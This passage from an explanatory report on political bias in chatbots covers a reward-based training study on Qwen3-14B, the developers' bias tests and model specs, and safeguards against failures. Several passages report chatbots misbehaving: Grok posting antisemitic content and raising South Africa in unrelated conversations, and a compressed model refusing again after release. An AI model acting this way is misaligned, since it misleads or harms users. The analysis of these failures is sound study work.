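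Another model gives the answers two scores. It scores equal framing by comparing the two answers and checking for 38 techniques that can favour one side, such as loaded words or extra caveats. It scores helpfulness by whether each answer does what the user asked. Both scores are needed because a chatbot that hedged about everything would score well on equal framing but help nobody, and one that wrote propaganda for whichever side the user named would score well on helpfulness but mislead people.

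Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model from Alibaba, on about 1,000 requests. They took about 500 political subjects from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and used them in two ways:

- Half the requests asked how good or bad a particular position, policy or person is. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each answer for helpfulness and penalised refusals and hedging.
- The other half simply asked the model to tell the user about a subject. Gemini had already written one answer with a subtle left-wing spin and one with a subtle right-wing spin, under instructions to avoid false claims. It placed the model's answer on a scale between those two and gave the highest score to the midpoint.

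Reinforcement learning then made high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. For the "tell me about" requests, the researchers multiplied two scores:

reward = balance × helpfulness

Each answer's score is its balance points multiplied by its helpfulness points. An answer gets 4 points for balance if it sits at the midpoint, 2 if it has a slight slant and 1 if it has a strong one. It gets 3 points for helpfulness if it is substantive, 1 if it sits on the fence and 0 if it is useless. A balanced, substantive answer scores 12. A balanced but evasive answer scores only 4, less than the 6 for a substantive answer with a slight slant, so the model gains little by being vague.

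| Model | Equal framing | Helpfulness on political requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (best commercial model) | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with Anthropic's instructions to be even-handed | 50.8% | 52.4% |

Two of the test's five wordings closely resemble the training requests, but the model also improved greatly on the other three. GPT-5.5 marked the test and a different model judged the training, so the model had not simply learned what its training judge scored highly. Three other judging models also ranked the trained model first, although DeepSeek's model gave it only 45.2 per cent for equal framing.

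The last two rows suggest that a system prompt is a poor substitute for this training. Anthropic's instructions made Claude's framing more equal but its answers less helpful by about the same amount. A developer who relies on a prompt may reduce slant only by making the chatbot more cautious.

The training also affected subjects it didn't cover. The researchers asked the model to choose between outcomes for different groups of people, and used its choices to calculate how much it valued their lives. At first it valued white people's lives about 38 times as much, on average, as those of people in other racial groups. Training reduced this to about 3 times. The ideological generalisation that Graham and colleagues studied as a problem can therefore be useful too. The model's policy preferences also moved towards the centre, from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale that put a simulated Kamala Harris at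 −9.6 and a simulated Mitt Romney at +9.5.

These results show little downside, but none of the scores measures factual accuracy. The helpfulness judge in the test gives credit for persuasive writing, including emotional appeals, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots made more false claims under several of the conditions that made them more persuasive. Checking the model's facts before and after training would show whether it also makes more false claims. The high helpfulness score also means that, when asked, the model will write a one-sided case for nearly anything on the list, which includes the far-right commentator Nick Fuentes.

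The method depends on the two spun answers being equally slanted. If a model spins one side more weakly, the midpoint shifts, and training will teach that slant as balance. When Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to write the answers, only 44.6 per cent of the pairs were usable, mostly because the left and right versions were too similar, compared with 97.6 per cent for Gemini. They also tested only single questions, mostly about American politics, so their results don't show whether the model stays even-handed in a long conversation.

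### What do the developers' own tests measure?

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) also uses paired requests, with 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. They include requests for essays, stories and jokes, as well as questions about evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades each pair on whether the two responses have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It separately records refusals and whether an answer acknowledges the other side.

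OpenAI grades one answer at a time. Its test has 100 topics with five questions on each, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing without a valid reason

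Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. The worst scores among those earlier models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. These numbers are hard to interpret because even OpenAI's own examples of objective answers didn't score zero. The differences between types of question are more informative. The models did worse on charged questions than on neutral ones, and charged liberal questions affected them more than charged conservative ones. OpenAI's test can therefore detect a model that takes on the user's politics. But it leaves out web search, so it would miss a slant that comes from the chatbot's choice of sources, which may have been the case with Grok's election recommendations.

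Brookings objects that the companies disclose too little to tell how they developed these tests, whether a developer could game them, and whether anyone outside has audited them. This objection applies more to OpenAI, which has published only sample questions and simplified grading instructions, than to Anthropic, which released its questions and its grader's instructions. Phan and colleagues used Anthropic's materials to test newer models. The table shows the even-handedness scores.

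| Developer | Anthropic's results, November 2025 | Phan and colleagues' results, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 91% |
| xAI | Grok 4: 96% | Grok 4.3: 53% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 95% | Claude Opus 4.7: 90% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 89% | GPT-5.5: 90% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick: 66% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | Not tested | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 82% |

Small differences in the 2025 results mean little, partly because Anthropic gave Claude its usual system prompt and tested GPT-5 without one. Anthropic also ran Grok 4 with xAI's prompt, so a different set-up could explain part of Grok's fall. But Grok 4.3 also did badly on Phan and colleagues' own test. OpenAI's models varied a lot on that test too, so a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next. The average of each model's two scores fell from 64.7 per cent for GPT-5 to 43.0 for GPT-5.2,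 then rose to 57.2 for GPT-5.5.

Publishing a test lets outsiders repeat it, but also lets developers train on the questions. An independent tester could avoid this by keeping some questions secret. The graders need checking too. As graders, Claude and GPT-5 agreed on 92 per cent of individual pairs, while humans in a similar exercise agreed on 85 per cent. This shows that the models apply the rules consistently, but two models with the same slant would also agree.

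Neither company's test checks facts. A chatbot could get a perfect score for even-handedness by writing two equally detailed and equally misleading essays. A developer could fix this by adding pairs of false claims, one popular on the left and one on the right, and checking that the model corrects both. Feng and colleagues' partisan versions of RoBERTa would have failed such a test, although their overall accuracy barely changed.

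### What do the written principles require?

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from early 2025, embraces "intellectual freedom" and says the Spec is meant to cover every reason for refusing a request. This is a sensible way to loosen restrictions because it makes the developer justify each refusal and keeps the justified ones in place.

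In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about, and supporting human agency means helping people understand and choose for themselves. These values favour giving users facts and arguments over steering them towards a conclusion.

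In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar in practice to the old one. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases. This would be a serious weakness for political answers, because the difficult cases are often ones where the two sides disagree about the facts.

Anthropic has a shorter list of principles for political subjects, and xAI's nearest equivalent is Grok's published prompts. The table compares what the three companies ask for.

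| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI (prompt of July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing | Only for stated reasons; an unjustified political refusal counts as bias | Make the best case for most viewpoints on request | Do not shy away from politically incorrect claims |
| Several views | Cover them where more than one is legitimate, unless the user asks for one side | Present them where there is no empirical or moral consensus | Look for sources that represent all parties |
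| Facts | Be truthful and admit uncertainty | Be accurate and comprehensive on any topic | Substantiate claims well, but assume that media viewpoints are biased |

The rules on presenting several views are similar, but xAI also tells its model in advance, through the prompt, which sources to distrust. That can affect factual answers as well as opinions, since a chatbot often has only news reports to rely on.

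Anthropic's principles conflict with part of its training. Since early 2024, it has trained Claude towards a set of character traits, including avoiding rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views". But the best case for a viewpoint is likely to change some readers' minds. This conflict may help explain Claude's low helpfulness score in Phan and colleagues' test. Anthropic describes the traits as experimental and says it regularly revises them.

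### Can a chatbot be neutral?

Brookings argues that full neutrality is unattainable, citing three reasons from a June 2025 study by Stanford researchers: training text already contains biases, users bring their own political signals, and a moderate position is still a political position. Better data could reduce the first problem, but engineering cannot remove the last. For example, someone who thinks taxes should stay as they are disagrees with everyone who wants to change them.

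Even a test of equal treatment requires political judgements. In their list, Phan and colleagues pair subjects they class as left-wing with ones they class as right-wing, such as empathy with logic and affirmative action with meritocracy. Many people on both sides would reject those pairings, and a different list might produce different scores.

The Stanford researchers therefore recommend approximating neutrality, for example by refusing some political questions, presenting all reasonable viewpoints, or labelling biased answers as biased. Refusal suits only a few questions, such as whom to vote for. Presenting several views works well for disputes about values. A label helps only if the developer knows about the slant.

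Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the midpoint between left and right isn't necessarily what most people would accept. They suggest that developers could instead aim for the conclusions of a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group of people who study an issue and then recommend a policy. They also suggest that language models could simulate one. A real assembly would have a better claim to legitimacy than an arbitrary midpoint, but a simulated one could reproduce the slant of the models used to play its members.

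A developer who tries too hard to be neutral risks false balance, presenting a fringe view as the equal of a well-supported one. Phan and colleagues list this among the techniques their judge should look for, but other parts of their method could encourage it. One of their test pairs is veganism and the carnivore diet. Which diet is healthier is mostly a factual question, and the evidence may be stronger for one of them. If so, a model that argued for both with equal confidence would score well on equal framing but mislead people who followed its advice.

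A developer can best avoid these failures by applying the same standard of evidence to both sides and accepting that the conclusions may differ. A fair answer about the rent cap in the invented city of Eastmere would state the fall in construction as a fact, even if supporters of the cap dislike it, and leave open whether the cap was worthwhile. Where experts disagree about the facts, the answer should report how many take each view and why. Someone still has to decide when a question is settled, and a developer can make that decision easier to challenge by having the chatbot cite its evidence.

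### Which safeguards would have caught the known failures?

The most useful precaution is to test the model on subjects far from the one the developer adjusted. A test like the one by Graham and colleagues would reveal that a model trained on workplace policy had moved left on other issues. A few requests for historical pictures would have exposed the fault in Google's image generator. In May 2025, almost any set of ordinary questions would have shown that Grok was bringing up South Africa in unrelated conversations.

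These tests should use the exact product customers will get, under realistic conditions. Perplexity checked the full-precision version of R1 1776, while its customers used a compressed version that had started refusing again. xAI would have had to test Grok on hostile threads to catch its antisemitic posts of July 2025.

Previewing a change with few-shot prompting takes fewer resources but is less reliable, since it would have revealed the leftward spread from the economics answers but not the rightward one. A shift in the preview is therefore a good reason to stop, but a developer can't assume the change is safe if none appears. If the planned change is a new system prompt, a developer can instead test that prompt directly on a fixed set of questions before release. The New York Times ran this kind of test from outside xAI with 41 questions, and xAI could have run one before its July update.

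Public system prompts have already let people spot one failure, the February 2025 line about sources critical of Musk and Trump. Publication didn't help in July because the published files were incomplete. Willison's proposal to publish them automatically would close that gap. If xAI's account of unauthorised edits is right, requiring a second person to approve every change would probably have stopped both the February line and the May one, though neither measure reveals anything about training.

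Releasing an update gradually limits the damage from faults that earlier tests miss. If xAI had first applied its update of 7 July 2025 to one reply in a hundred, its staff could have seen the hateful posts while they were still few. The same approach would have suited Grok's image editing tools. But gradual release works only if enough people are watching, and Grok's safety team was reportedly tiny. It also works best for obvious failures, since a chatbot that leaves out one side's best evidence could pass through every stage without anyone complaining.

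Developers can also let users choose a political stance openly. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be objective by default "with the user in control", and Anthropic lets businesses that build on Claude configure it to reflect their values. If Grok had offered an open choice, its users would have known which way it was meant to lean.

Choosing a stance openly would not make a chatbot more accurate. Gab openly advertises Arya as conservative, but that wouldn't excuse the falsehoods in its reported instructions. A developer who offers several stances should give every version the same factual tests and let the user's choice affect only how the chatbot weighs values. In Eastmere, versions for tenants and builders could disagree about the rent cap, but both would have to report that construction fell by a fifth.
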